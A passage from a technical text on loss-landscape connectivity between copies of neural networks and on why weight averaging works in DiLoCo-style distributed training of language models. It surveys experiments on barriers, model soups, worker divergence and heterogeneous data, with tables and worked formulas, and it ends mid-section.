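Frankle and colleagues measured how much shared training two copies of a network need to stay in the same basin. They trained a network for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end on the same data, varying only the order and random augmentation of the images. They then measured the error barrier between the finished copies and averaged it over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders. If the average barrier was below 2 percentage points, they called the network stable at step k.

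They chose a threshold of 2 percentage points to allow for noise, and because earlier researchers had found increases in error of about that size along curved paths they regarded as flat. The threshold is generous. The image classifier ResNet-20 has a test error of 8.3%, so a mixture of two copies could make almost a quarter more mistakes than the copies themselves and still pass.

With k = 0 the copies share nothing but their random starting weights. Only LeNet, a digit classifier with 266,000 weights, was stable from there, and its error rose by less than a point along the line. For every larger network, the error between the copies climbed to the level of random guessing. All of them became stable later, well before they had finished learning:

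| Network | Images | Stable from | Test error at that point | Final test error | Final distance between copies, relative to the distance a full run travels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | about 25% | 8.3% | more than half |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.5%) | about 20% | 6.3% | more than half |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | 55% | 24% | about a quarter |
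| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | 33% | 22% | about half |

These figures are for errors on test images. On training images, which are closer to what "basin" describes, the two ImageNet networks had slightly higher barriers. By that measure, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any k that Frankle and colleagues tried.

Copies made later also have less time to separate, because a network copied at step k of a T-step run trains for only T − k more steps. To test whether this alone explained the result, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full T steps regardless of k, restarting the learning-rate schedule each time. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so the result depended on how far the network had developed before it was copied.

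The common-basin argument infers a shared basin from closeness, which is a weak step. These copies shared a basin without being close, as the last column of the table shows. As k increased, the distance between the finished copies shrank gradually, with no sudden change where the barrier disappeared. Distance alone is therefore weak evidence of whether an average will work, and in these networks the low-loss region was far wider than a cautious guarantee based on curvature would suggest.

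Frankle and colleagues also measured barriers during training, which are more relevant to DiLoCo than barriers at the end. They interpolated between copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 after every epoch, which is about 390 steps at their batch size. Copies that were stable at the end were generally stable at every epoch. The barrier between copies made at initialization grew rapidly, partly because its maximum possible height, the difference between the copies' own error and that of random guessing, increases as the networks improve.

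### How a ridge forms between two copies

Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, tracked the loss landscape between two copies of a ResNet-20 as they trained on CIFAR-10, using a setup modelled on that of Frankle and colleagues. Copies made at initialization had a wide ridge of high error between them throughout training. Copies made after one or two epochs descended together at first, but within 10 to 20 epochs a ridge, lower than the first, rose between them and lasted until the end of training. Copies made after 15 epochs had only a small bump between them.

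The middle case is the most instructive for distributed training. At about 390 steps per epoch, 10 to 20 epochs is roughly 4,000 to 8,000 steps. Workers that synchronized every 500 steps would have averaged their weights 8 to 16 times before the ridge appeared, returning to a single point each time. These step counts come from one small image classifier trained with SGD and won't carry over to a language model. But they show that two copies can fail the test at the end of training even if averaging them would have worked for a long period earlier on.

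Singh and colleagues picture the landscape as a mountainside with ridges at different heights. Two walkers who part near the summit may come down on opposite sides of the mountain, while two who part lower down have at most a minor ridge between them. They also derive a formula for the barrier. Let d be the difference between two finished copies, and let C₁ and C₂ be the curvature matrices at their positions. Both copies are at minima, so the gradient there is zero, and the loss near each copy is its own loss plus a curvature term. Combining the two approximations in proportion to the mixture gives

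barrier at α ≈ ½α(1 − α) · dᵀ[αC₁ + (1 − α)C₂]d.

By this formula, the barrier grows with the square of the distance between the copies and with the curvature along the line joining them. If the two curvatures are similar, the barrier is highest at the midpoint, which is the equal average of the copies.

The expression resembles the gain from averaging in a quadratic bowl, where the same kind of curvature term lowers the loss of the average. The sign differs because workers in the bowl are on its slopes, with gradients that point back toward each other, whereas here both copies are at minima. A quadratic bowl can have two separate minima only if it is flat along the line between them, and then the formula gives a barrier of zero. So if the formula predicts a positive barrier, the loss between the copies isn't quadratic, and the terms the formula leaves out can be as large as the one it keeps.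 For example, the loss (x² − 1)² has minima at 1 and −1, with curvature 8 at both, so the formula predicts a barrier of ½ × ¼ × 4 × 8 = 4, but the true barrier is 1.

Singh and colleagues found that the predictions were roughly the right size for copies made at different epochs, even though the copies were far apart. The formula is a reasonable guide to why some finished copies have higher barriers than others. It doesn't apply to DiLoCo's workers mid-run, because their gradients are not zero.

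### Mixing more than two copies

Measuring loss barriers between pairs of models doesn't rule out a bump in the middle of three or more. Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), includes a 2022 study in which Yunis and several colleagues tested for this. They trained a network to a chosen point, split it into many copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own data order. Then they drew random mixtures of all the finished copies and counted how often a mixture had a lower training loss than the nearest copy. For comparison, they also moved away from the copies in random directions.

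If the copies split late enough in training, nearly every mixture of them had a lower loss than the nearest copy, while random moves nearly always increased the loss. This held for a regression task and for several networks trained on CIFAR-10. The split could still come early, when the training loss was far from its final value and often had not yet halved. The equal average that DiLoCo computes is one such mixture, so this result is more relevant to distributed training than a measurement of the barrier between two copies.

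Yunis and colleagues also measured how many directions the copies spread in, using the singular values of a matrix containing all their weights. Singular values measure how far a set of points spreads in each of its main directions. The copies spread in every direction that their number allowed, including in a test with more than 300 copies of a small network. If they had differed in only a few directions, most of the singular values would have been close to zero. This result is much stronger than finding that the loss stays flat along lines between a few pairs, and it makes a hidden rise in loss in the middle of the group unlikely for these networks.

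Yunis and colleagues looked for a moment when training enters a bowl-shaped region and stays there, which would be the simplest explanation, but could not find one. The curvature matrix nearly always had some negative curvature, though it was tiny compared with the largest positive curvature. The loss on the line between two possible next steps looked convex almost throughout training, even before the earliest split point that led to a shared region. Neither measurement changed at the point when copies began to end up in a shared region. A developer would therefore have to make copies and train them to find out whether they would still average well at the end of training.

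A later chapter of the thesis does identify a difference between copies that average well and copies that don't. Yunis found that copies with no barrier between them shared a small number of top singular vectors, the input directions that a weight matrix stretches most, while copies with a barrier shared hardly any. These vectors tend to settle early in training. This is a correlation, but Yunis also ran a control. Branches from separate early runs, given the same split time and the same data order after the split, had neither a low barrier nor shared singular vectors. Shared early training therefore makes the difference, and seeing the same examples in the same order afterwards cannot replace it.

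### Very wide networks

Very wide networks may average well even without shared starting weights. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged pairs of networks trained separately from different random weights, without reordering the units to match. The average became more accurate as they widened the layers, until its accuracy was comparable to that of the original networks. At 16 times the usual width, the average of two digit classifiers was 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and the average of two VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 was 1.3 points less accurate. For ResNet-20, the average was 2.7 points less accurate even at 32 times the usual width, which would fail the 2-point test.

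The loss did not improve as the accuracy did. Ito and colleagues trace this to the signal shrinking as it passes through the averaged network. In a wide enough network, they find, the output of layer ℓ in the equal average is close to (½)^ℓ times the sum of the two parents' outputs at that layer. After four layers, the averaged network's output is therefore about one eighth of the parents' average output. This doesn't change the ranking of the possible answers, so accuracy is preserved, but the network is much less confident. For example, if the parents' average score is 8 for the right answer and 0 for each of nine wrong ones, the softmax gives the right answer a probability of 99.7%, for a loss of 0.003. Dividing the scores by eight cuts the probability to 23% and raises the loss to 1.46.

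Ito and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the averaged network's scores by a constant fitted on a fifth of the test images. The loss barrier on the remaining images then fell to between 0.01 and 0.09. Developers judge language models mainly by the probabilities they assign, so an averaged language model that needs this correction would look very poor without it.

The effect also depended on the weight matrices having low rank, meaning they act on relatively few directions. When Ito and colleagues weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower the rank, the averages failed again. All their experiments used small image datasets. The result still complicates the rule that independently trained networks cannot be averaged, and it means width could help distributed training in addition to the shared start.

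Matching the units still helped measurably in slightly narrower networks. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) took pairs of separately trained ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the usual width and reordered the units of one to match the other. Moving the weights of one network a tenth of the way toward the other then raised its test accuracy by 0.18 points on average. Without the reordering, the same move lowered accuracy by 0.07 points. Moving the same distance toward a random point did not change accuracy, so the small gain came from the other network's training rather than from simply disturbing the weights.

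### Low loss between models that behave differently

Two models can have a line of low loss between them and still give different answers. Frankle and colleagues counted the images that two finished copies labelled differently. For full networks, this number stayed about the same at nearly every k, so copies in the same basin disagreed about as often as copies separated by a high barrier.

The pattern was different for networks from which Frankle and colleagues had pruned most of the weights. Copies of the pruned ResNet-20 disagreed on about 1,100 test images when a barrier separated them and on about 350 when no barrier did. Better accuracy explains only part of this drop. The copies' error rates limited the possible disagreement to about 2,200 images in the first case and 1,700 in the second, so the actual disagreement fell from 50% of the maximum to 21%.

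Yunis and colleagues similarly found that copies in the same low-loss region can disagree. They collected the training images that every copy in such a region classified correctly. For networks that did not fit the data perfectly, this set was much smaller than the set a typical copy got right. Some shrinkage is expected, since ten models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently are all right on only 35% of images. Still, mixtures of the copies inside the region were more accurate than the copies themselves, so the mixtures were not limited to the images that every copy got right.

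For squared-error loss, a short calculation shows how this can happen. Let e be the difference between a model's outputs and the targets, and let Δ be the change in its outputs as its weights move. The loss then changes by

2⟨e, Δ⟩ + ‖Δ‖²,

where both terms are averages over the examples. If the model fits its data exactly, e is zero and only the squared term remains. A typical output change of 0.03 then adds only 0.0009 to the loss, so a plot of the loss looks flat while the outputs are visibly moving.

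In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) report a preliminary experiment on digit classifiers. They copied networks partway through training, including the optimizer's running averages, and trained the two copies in each pair on different data orders up to epoch 500. Most of the 31 pairs had low loss along the line between the copies, while the barriers between separately trained networks were much larger. The standard for counting a pair as connected was loose, since it allowed the loss to rise by up to ten times the copies' own loss, though that loss was very small by then. On test images, the loss and error stayed steady along the line even where the outputs varied appreciably.

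The same experiment suggests part of what copies inherit from the original network. A trained network has many directions in which its weights can move without changing its outputs on a given dataset. In convolutional networks, two copies made at epoch 50 shared 60% of these directions after training, while copies made at epoch 200 or 250 shared about 75%. Moving along a shared direction harms neither copy, so averaging should do less damage when more of the difference between the copies lies in these directions. Lanzillotta and Hofmann did not show that this is why the averages worked.

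The curvature can also change along the line between two copies when the loss barely does. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, repeated the copying experiment with ResNet-20 and measured both the loss and the largest curvature at points between the finished copies. The curvature rose toward the middle. When they copied the network later in training, the rise in loss shrank quickly, but the rise in curvature persisted. A larger network on the more difficult CIFAR-100 dataset behaved similarly.

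Noisy training tends to drift toward flatter regions, so a low-loss path that is sharper in the middle tends to push models toward its ends. Di Carlo and colleagues showed this drift on curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks. They placed a model partway along such a path, trained it with SGD, and moved it back to the nearest point of the path every 15 steps. The model drifted toward the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly along the way. Smaller batches and higher learning rates, which both add noise, made it drift faster, and momentum and the Adam optimizer strengthened the effect. Training can therefore leave two copies in separate places even when a low-loss path connects them.

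It is not clear what this means for repeated averaging. If DiLoCo's workers also had a sharper region between them, each round would begin at a point from which noise would push them away again. But Di Carlo and colleagues measured copies that had trained apart until they converged, while the theory of local SGD predicts that workers that average regularly will drift together toward lower curvature. Loss measurements alone can't settle the question, so a test on real workers would also need to measure the curvature at their average.

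### Averaging fine-tuned models once

Fine-tuning adapts a model that has already been trained for a long time on general data, a stage called pretraining. Copies of a pretrained model that are fine-tuned separately therefore start from a checkpoint late in a very long run, much like copies made at a large k. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang found no barrier between image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but they did find one between models trained from random weights.

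*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a practical method. A model soup is the average of several models fine-tuned from one starting point with different settings, such as different learning rates. According to Kiss and colleagues' summary, the average was more accurate and more robust than the individual models. A soup is a single model of ordinary size, so it takes less compute to run than an ensemble, which runs several models on every input and averages their outputs.

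The success of model soups is evidence that copies trained from a shared pretrained checkpoint can stay in one basin even when their training settings differ. But researchers can exclude any model that makes a soup worse on held-out data, whereas DiLoCo has to average every worker's weights at each synchronization. Soups also show only that the final average performs well, not that training can continue from it, as DiLoCo requires.

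Language models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint do not always stay in the same basin. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of one pretrained language model on text-classification tasks, using different random seeds. The models fell into clusters, with low loss along the lines between models in the same cluster and large barriers between clusters. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the clusters also relied on different shortcuts. When the test sentences changed in style, models in one cluster behaved as though word order did not matter, while models in another relied on patterns of syntax.

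Models in one basin can disagree on many individual examples, as described above, but in the clusters, being in the same basin went with a similar way of generalizing. In both kinds of study, two models with the same accuracy on ordinary test data could be separated by a barrier, so accuracy alone would not have shown which copies could be averaged.

Crisostomi's thesis offers an explanation of successful merges that relies less on the shape of a basin. It shows that, under standard assumptions, the change fine-tuning makes to a model's weights approximates a gradient step. In the simplest case, each copy takes one step on the loss over all of its own data. Merging is then the same as local SGD with H = 1, an ordinary gradient step on the average of the copies' losses, and no copy has moved far enough for ridges in the loss between them to matter. The approximation weakens as the copies train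 for longer, and the shape of the loss between them becomes important again.

### How far the tests apply to distributed training

Most of these experiments used image classifiers, many small enough to train in hours on one chip. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* extends the study of low-loss paths to generative models, but it covers only independently trained ones, not the copies with a shared starting point that matter here. Language models differ from the classifiers in size, data and usually optimizer. Many of the flattest regions also appeared when networks were trained on the same data for hundreds of epochs, until the training loss was almost zero, and developers don't train language models this way.

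Most of the tests also compared two copies at a time. The hull experiments are the main exception, but their copies all shared an early phase of training. These experiments do not show what happens among many copies that start from random weights and are averaged regularly.

The largest difference from distributed training is still that the copies in these experiments were never synchronized after they split. ResNet-20 copies made at initialization trained apart for 63,000 steps, while a DiLoCo worker trains for about 500 between synchronizations. Passing the test after such a long separation is strong evidence that more frequent averaging would also work, at least from the same point in training, but failing it is only weak evidence that it wouldn't.

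DiLoCo also tolerates a slightly worse average than a one-time merge does, because the workers can repair it in the next round. A 2-point rise in error would spoil a finished model, but in the middle of a run it might only require some extra training steps. Small increases in error could still add up over many rounds, and a single measurement of the barrier cannot show whether they do.

DiLoCo has trained language models from random initialization, even though the copies did not stay in the same basin for nearly every network that Frankle and colleagues copied at initialization. Taken literally, that earlier result would suggest that local training must begin with a data-parallel phase. An experiment to connect the two results would measure the loss at many mixtures of all the workers' weights just before they are averaged, and compare it with the loss of the workers themselves. It would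 do this at several points in a run, including the first few rounds.

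## Language-model training with repeated averaging

Douillard and colleagues tested repeated averaging on language models with 60, 150 and 400 million weights, using C4, a large collection of web text. For their main experiment, they trained the 150-million-weight model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, copied it to eight workers, and ran DiLoCo for another 64,000 steps with H = 500. Each worker used batches of 512 text sequences, so the eight workers together processed 4,096 sequences per step.

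They scored the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 15 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token (a word or piece of a word) as if 15 candidates were equally likely.

| Training after step 24,000 | Text processed | Steps in sequence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 64,000 | 16.23 |
| Data-parallel, batch 8 times as large | 8× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
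| DiLoCo, 8 workers | 8× | 64,000 | 15.02 |
| One worker, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 512,000 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat data-parallel training by 0.28 in perplexity, or about 0.018 in loss, on the same amount of computation and with 128 exchanges instead of 64,000. The run with eight times as many sequential steps did better still, but took eight times as long.

Two features of the comparison probably helped DiLoCo. First, the eight workers processed about 268 billion tokens, compared with 3 billion under the common rule of 20 tokens per weight. With that many tokens, a larger batch brings little benefit, which makes the data-parallel baseline easier to beat. Second, Douillard and colleagues searched over the outer optimizer's settings but list only one inner learning rate, so the large-batch baseline may not have used its best learning rate. When Horoi and colleagues tuned both methods and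 kept to 20 tokens per weight, DiLoCo with eight workers reached a loss of 2.950, compared with 2.881 for data-parallel training.

### Random and clustered data

Most of the DiLoCo experiments used heterogeneous data. Douillard and colleagues grouped the documents by similarity, using the internal features of a pretrained model, and gave each worker one cluster. For comparison, they also divided the documents at random. The final perplexities were nearly the same:

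| Data | 1 worker | 4 workers | 8 workers | 16 workers | 64 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (IID) | 16.23 | 15.23 | 15.08 | 15.02 | 14.95 |
| Clustered (non-IID) | 16.23 | 15.18 | 15.02 | 14.91 | 14.96 |

Runs with random data progressed faster early in training, but the clustered runs caught up. The paper has one number for each setting, so differences of about 0.05 could be chance. The clusters varied in size and were very uneven with 64 workers. Douillard and colleagues weighted each worker's pseudo-gradient by the number of examples in its cluster.

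Each worker took the same number of steps in every run, so 64 workers processed eight times as much text as eight workers. The improvement was only 0.13 on random data and 0.06 on clustered data. The table therefore shows how much extra computation helps, not the effect of splitting a fixed amount of computation among more workers.

All these scores are for the shared model. They are good evidence that repeated averaging produces a good model, even when the workers' data differ. The paper does not report the workers' own scores just before each synchronization, which we would also need to judge whether an average is better than the models that went into it.

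DiLoCo improved on a single worker by 4.3% for the 60-million-weight model and by about 7.5% for the two larger ones. Douillard and colleagues suggest that larger models may suffer less interference when averaged, or that they may make better use of very long training. Because the single worker saw an eighth of the text, this comparison cannot separate the two explanations. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) later found that well-tuned DiLoCo improves with model size faster than data-parallel training does.

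### Longer rounds and missed synchronizations

Douillard and colleagues varied H from 50 to 2,000 on clustered data. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher at H = 1,000 than at H = 50, with a twentieth of the communication. Synchronizing more often than every 500 steps brought little improvement. If a high ridge regularly formed between workers after a few hundred steps, we would expect perplexity to rise sharply once rounds exceeded that length. The small increase up to 1,000 steps is indirect evidence that such ridges did not regularly form.

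The evidence is indirect because H changes more than the distance between workers. With an outer momentum of 0.9, the outer optimizer has a memory of roughly ten rounds, which is 500 steps at H = 50 and 10,000 steps at H = 1,000. *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025) notes that, because H also controls the outer optimizer, DiLoCo can improve when workers communicate less often, although one would expect more communication always to help.

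A poor result at large H would not prove that the workers had left a common basin. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) note in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* that with optimizers such as AdamW, local training can differ from data-parallel training from the first step, even with identical starting weights and IID data. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, in the direction opposite to that weight's gradient. Suppose two workers compute gradients of 3 and −1 for one weight. Data-parallel training averages these to 1 and takes a full step downhill. Two local workers instead take full steps in opposite directions, so the average of their weights doesn't move. Averaging loses progress here even though no ridge in the loss separates the workers.

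In another experiment, Douillard and colleagues randomly dropped some workers' pseudo-gradients at the end of each round, and a dropped worker continued from its own weights instead of the shared ones. With half of the pseudo-gradients dropped, a worker trained alone for two rounds on average, and about one in sixteen of these stretches lasted at least 2,500 steps. Perplexity spiked temporarily during training, and the spikes were worse at higher drop rates. But on clustered data with half dropped, the final perplexity was only 2.1% higher than with perfect communication.

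This is better evidence of tolerance than the H sweep, because workers that had last synchronized at different times still averaged well enough for training to recover. The spikes may mean that some of the averages were poor, but Douillard and colleagues did not measure the loss between the workers at those moments, so this is uncertain.

### Gains from the outer optimizer alone

DiLoCo also helped with only one worker. When Douillard and colleagues applied the outer optimizer to that worker's pseudo-gradient every 500 steps, training converged faster and reached a better final perplexity than ordinary training. A single worker has no others to share a basin with, so at least part of DiLoCo's advantage over ordinary single-worker training comes from its outer optimizer. Agarwala's theory of the two-level scheme also predicts that a gain is possible with one worker.

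Horoi and colleagues' experiments give an idea of the size of this gain. They trained a model with 178 million weights and synchronized every 30 steps. These are the final losses:

| Method | 1 worker | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, outer Nesterov momentum | 2.869 | 2.950 |
| DiLoCo, outer SGD without momentum | 2.887 | 2.990 |
| Data-parallel AdamW | 2.881 | 2.881 |

Every run used the same total amount of text. With one worker, DiLoCo beat ordinary training by 0.012, but only with momentum. Eight workers without momentum still produced a working language model, though it was 0.109 worse than the one from data-parallel training. The basin argument best describes DiLoCo without momentum, because each new shared model then lies on the line through the old shared model and the workers' average.

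In the original experiments, Douillard and colleagues found that outer SGD performed clearly worse than Nesterov momentum. Of the learning rates they tried for SGD, they chose 0.5, which moves the shared weights only halfway to the average, so the exact average was not the best place to start the next round.

The method also tolerated other deviations from the average. When Douillard and colleagues set half of the values in each worker's pseudo-gradient to zero before averaging, perplexity rose by 0.39%. With three quarters set to zero, it rose by 1.66%. We would expect such small increases if the average lay in a broad region of low loss, but the next 500 steps of training could also have made up for a somewhat worse starting point.

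### Angles between pseudo-gradients

Douillard and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the workers' pseudo-gradients to understand why DiLoCo tolerated long rounds and differences in the workers' data. Cosine similarity is 1 when two workers have moved in the same direction, 0 when their directions are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite.

Similarity was much higher between workers with random data than between workers with clustered data, and it hardly varied from pair to pair. Similarity was also higher with longer rounds for both kinds of data. This may seem surprising, because workers that train alone for longer have more time to drift apart.

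A simple model resolves the puzzle. Suppose that in every step a worker moves a distance m in a direction common to all the workers, plus a random distance n in a direction of its own. After H steps the common movement adds up to Hm, but the random parts partly cancel and add up to only about √H × n. The cosine similarity between two workers is then

H²m² / (H²m² + Hn²) = H / (H + n²/m²).

If the random part of each step is about 22 times as long as the common part, then n²/m² is 500, and the similarity is 0.33 for H = 250, 0.5 for H = 500 and 0.67 for H = 1,000. The workers are further apart after 1,000 steps than after 250, but their common movement has grown faster than the distance between them. Douillard and colleagues give the same explanation, that the noise of SGD averages out over a longer round.

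With IID data, the similarity also rose toward the end of training, as the learning rate fell to zero. Lower noise probably explains part of this too. In steep directions, the gap formula for SGD predicts that the variance of the scatter levels off at a value proportional to the learning rate, so a lower learning rate leaves less random movement to hide the common part.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, used related measurements to decide when workers should synchronize. They compute D, the mean squared length of the workers' pseudo-gradients, and a coherence score C, which for k workers is k times the squared length of the average pseudo-gradient, divided by D. If all the pseudo-gradients have the same length and every pair has cosine similarity c, then

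C = 1 + (k − 1)c.

With eight workers (k = 8), C is 1 if they move at right angles to each other and 8 if they move identically. The mean squared worker gap is D(1 − C/k), so workers can move a long way without ending up far apart if C stays close to k. He and colleagues lengthened the rounds when drift and coherence stayed close to their usual values and shortened them when either got worse. This method used 27% fewer synchronizations than DiLoCo and reached a slightly lower training loss. They argue that later training tolerates longer rounds because the learning rate is lower, which fits the rising similarity in the DiLoCo paper.

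With clustered data, the average similarity did not rise as the learning rate fell, but its spread grew. The pseudo-gradients were less alike with eight clusters than with four. The length of the averaged pseudo-gradient fell in proportion to 1/√k, which matches the formula for C when the workers move nearly at right angles to each other. With eight workers, the average move would then be about 35% as long as each worker's own.

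These angles led Douillard and colleagues to suspect that each worker "seems to fall in a different nearby loss basin". They did not measure the loss barriers between workers, and workers can move at right angles even within a single basin. Suppose one worker's data give the loss (x − 1)² and the other's give (y − 1)². Starting from (0, 0), the workers move to (1, 0) and (0, 1), at right angles to each other. The overall loss, the mean of the two, has a single basin. It is 0.5 at each worker's position but 0.25 at their average.

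High cosine similarity between workers' updates doesn't rule out a barrier either. Suppose two workers start at (0, 0) and end at (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the loss depends on y as (y² − 1)². Their updates have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but this part of the loss is 0 at both workers and 1 at their average, so a barrier separates them.

The clustered data are therefore less of a problem for the common-basin explanation than Douillard and colleagues' remark suggests. Each worker may have moved toward a minimum of its own cluster's loss while all of them stayed in one basin of the overall loss. Or the workers may have been in separate basins, with barriers low enough for the next round of training to repair the damage from averaging. The perplexities and angles are consistent with both accounts.

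### Disagreement between workers just before averaging

Nobody seems to have published measurements of the loss barriers between language-model workers at synchronization. Horoi and colleagues, for example, cite the common basin as the usual justification for merging models, but their own evidence is the final loss of the shared model. Other researchers have measured how far apart the workers' weights are and how much their predictions differ.

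Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed of these measurements in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, where they trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights on eight workers. Throughout training they tracked the average distance between each worker's weights and the mean weights. They also gave a fixed batch of text to the workers and to a model with the mean weights, and compared their next-token probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) distance, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

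| H | Largest weight distance | Largest JS distance | Perplexity after 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 0 | 0 | 17.53 |
| 100 | 65.5 | 0.21 | 18.65 |
| 500 | 148.1 | 0.26 | 22.67 |
| 1,000 | 204.2 | 0.27 | 28.17 |

Weight distance grew almost exactly in proportion to the square root of H. It increased by a factor of 2.26 when H rose from 100 steps to 500 (√5 ≈ 2.24), and by a factor of 3.12 when H rose from 100 to 1,000 (√10 ≈ 3.16). The gap formula predicts this growth for random walks in flat directions, although it assumes SGD and these workers used AdamW.

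The JS distance between the average's predictions and the workers' rose by less than a third while weight distance tripled, so most of the extra movement changed the outputs little. If averaging had produced a useless network on a high ridge, its predictions would have been very different from the workers'. The modest rise in JS distance is therefore some evidence against severe barriers, even at H = 1,000. It is weaker evidence than a barrier measurement, because JS distance measures how much the predictions differ but not which are better.

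Perplexity, however, got much worse with longer rounds, far more so than in Douillard and colleagues' sweep. In this experiment, the eight workers shared a batch of 512 sequences, while each of Douillard and colleagues' workers had 512 to itself. The run also lasted only about 19,000 steps, so with H = 1,000 the workers synchronized about 19 times, which gave an outer optimizer with a memory of ten rounds little time to make progress. Too few outer steps could explain much of the increase in perplexity, even if the workers never separated into different basins.

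Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues also found that JS distance tracked the quality of training much better than weight distance did, and that spikes in the loss usually coincided with spikes in JS distance. In the experiments on finished image classifiers, distance between copies was similarly a poor predictor of whether they would average well.

Dimlioglu and Choromanska plotted the loss around workers training image classifiers. They found the two directions in which the workers differed most from their average, then computed the loss on a grid of points in the plane through the average spanned by those directions. The plots show the region around the average well, but the workers appear only as projections. With more than three workers, their actual positions generally lie off the plane, and the loss there can differ from the loss at their projections.

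### Starting from random weights

DiLoCo can train a language model without any data-parallel phase. When Douillard and colleagues started all the workers from the same random weights, the final perplexity was only about 0.1 worse than with 24,000 steps of ordinary training first. The comparison somewhat favoured the random start, because they kept the total at 88,000 steps, so eight workers trained for the whole run and used 31% more computation.

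This is probably compatible with the high barriers that separated most image classifiers copied at initialization, because DiLoCo's workers return to common weights every 500 steps, while the ridges Singh and colleagues observed took thousands of steps to form. Each round also starts from a model that all the workers have helped to train. By the time a ridge might have formed, the shared model may have passed the point after which barriers no longer form between copies. If a language model behaved like ResNet-20, which reached that point 3% of the way through training, an 88,000-step run would reach it after about 2,600 steps, or five rounds.

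Workers probably also make smaller updates in the first rounds than in later ones. Douillard and colleagues raised the inner learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps, which is two rounds at H = 500. If the rise was linear, the learning rates in the first round add up to about a quarter of those in a round at full rate. In Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues' runs, disagreement between workers peaked at the end of this warm-up, when the model had already trained for 1,000 steps.

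The resets matter because disagreement accumulates without them. Suppose that each round adds an amount S to the workers' mean squared distance from their average, and that a synchronization leaves a fraction ρ of the total. Just before each synchronization, the squared distance then settles at

S / (1 − ρ).

Full averaging removes all disagreement, so ρ = 0 and the squared distance never exceeds S. If eight workers instead average in random pairs, ρ is about 0.43 and the squared distance settles at 1.75S. If they never synchronize, ρ = 1 and the squared distance reaches 128S after 128 rounds, so the workers are about 11 times as far from their average as after one round.

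By this reasoning, workers need to stay near each other but don't need to start each round identical. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues tested this by replacing the full average with averages between random pairs of workers. The largest weight distance rose from 65.5 to 234.8, but after 30 billion tokens the perplexity was only 2% worse than DiLoCo's (15.83 against 15.52). In shorter runs of 10 billion tokens, it was 4% worse with 8 workers and 11% worse with 16, so pairwise averaging works less well as workers are added. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that, for a model with 551 million weights, workers that exchanged weights with randomly chosen peers reached a lower loss than workers that averaged with everyone.

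These experiments weaken the resets but do not remove them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer to a controlled test in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning*, though with image classifiers. They trained 16 copies of a ResNet-18 with AdamW, each on a very different mixture of image classes. In every round, each copy had a 20% chance of averaging its weights with another copy chosen at random. They also measured the accuracy of the average of all 16 copies at each round, without using that average in training.

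The average was more accurate than the individual copies throughout training. In a control run where the copies never communicated, the average had an accuracy close to zero, even though the individual copies were about as accurate as those that did communicate. This is the best evidence that occasional communication keeps the workers' models suitable for averaging, rather than merely helping them learn.

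Zhu and colleagues' loss plot shows the copies in a high-loss ring around a central basin, with their average in the middle. The copies do poorly on the overall data because each was trained mainly on its own classes. This resembles the example of two workers at right angles, where both are on the walls of one bowl and their average is nearer the bottom. Like Dimlioglu and Choromanska's plot, it covers only one plane.

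Researchers have trained language models from a random start, with longer rounds, with randomly missed synchronizations and with partial averaging. In each case training usually still worked, though quality dropped somewhat. A matching control that never synchronizes the workers, but evaluates their average at every round, would test whether synchronization is also what allows language-model workers to be averaged successfully. The start of training is the most uncertain period, because no one has yet measured the loss at points between the workers' parameters in the first few rounds.

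Earlier results on image classifiers suggest that short rounds may not fully explain why averaging works. Douillard and colleagues describe a large ImageNet study in which local SGD without a data-parallel phase lost accuracy with 16 or more workers, even when rounds were only eight steps long. Eight steps leave very little time for a ridge to form, so either those networks were unusually fragile at the start, or they lost accuracy for some reason other than separate basins. The DiLoCo experiments changed the architecture, the data and both optimizers at once, so it is unclear which of these changes made the language models more tolerant.

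## When workers train on different data

When data is assigned to workers at random, the workers differ only because of batch noise, and averaging removes much of it. When their data come from different distributions, worker i trains to minimize its own loss, Lᵢ, but the developer wants the minimum of the joint loss L = (1/k) Σᵢ Lᵢ. Each worker then drifts steadily toward its own minimum, however large its batches are, and averaging does not necessarily cancel these drifts.

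### Two workers with different minima

Take a model with a single weight x. Worker 1 has the loss ½(x − 10)², with curvature 1 and its minimum at 10. Worker 2 has the loss 2x², with curvature 4 and its minimum at 0. The joint loss is the mean of the two, and its minimum is at x = 2, nearer to worker 2's because worker 2's loss has higher curvature.

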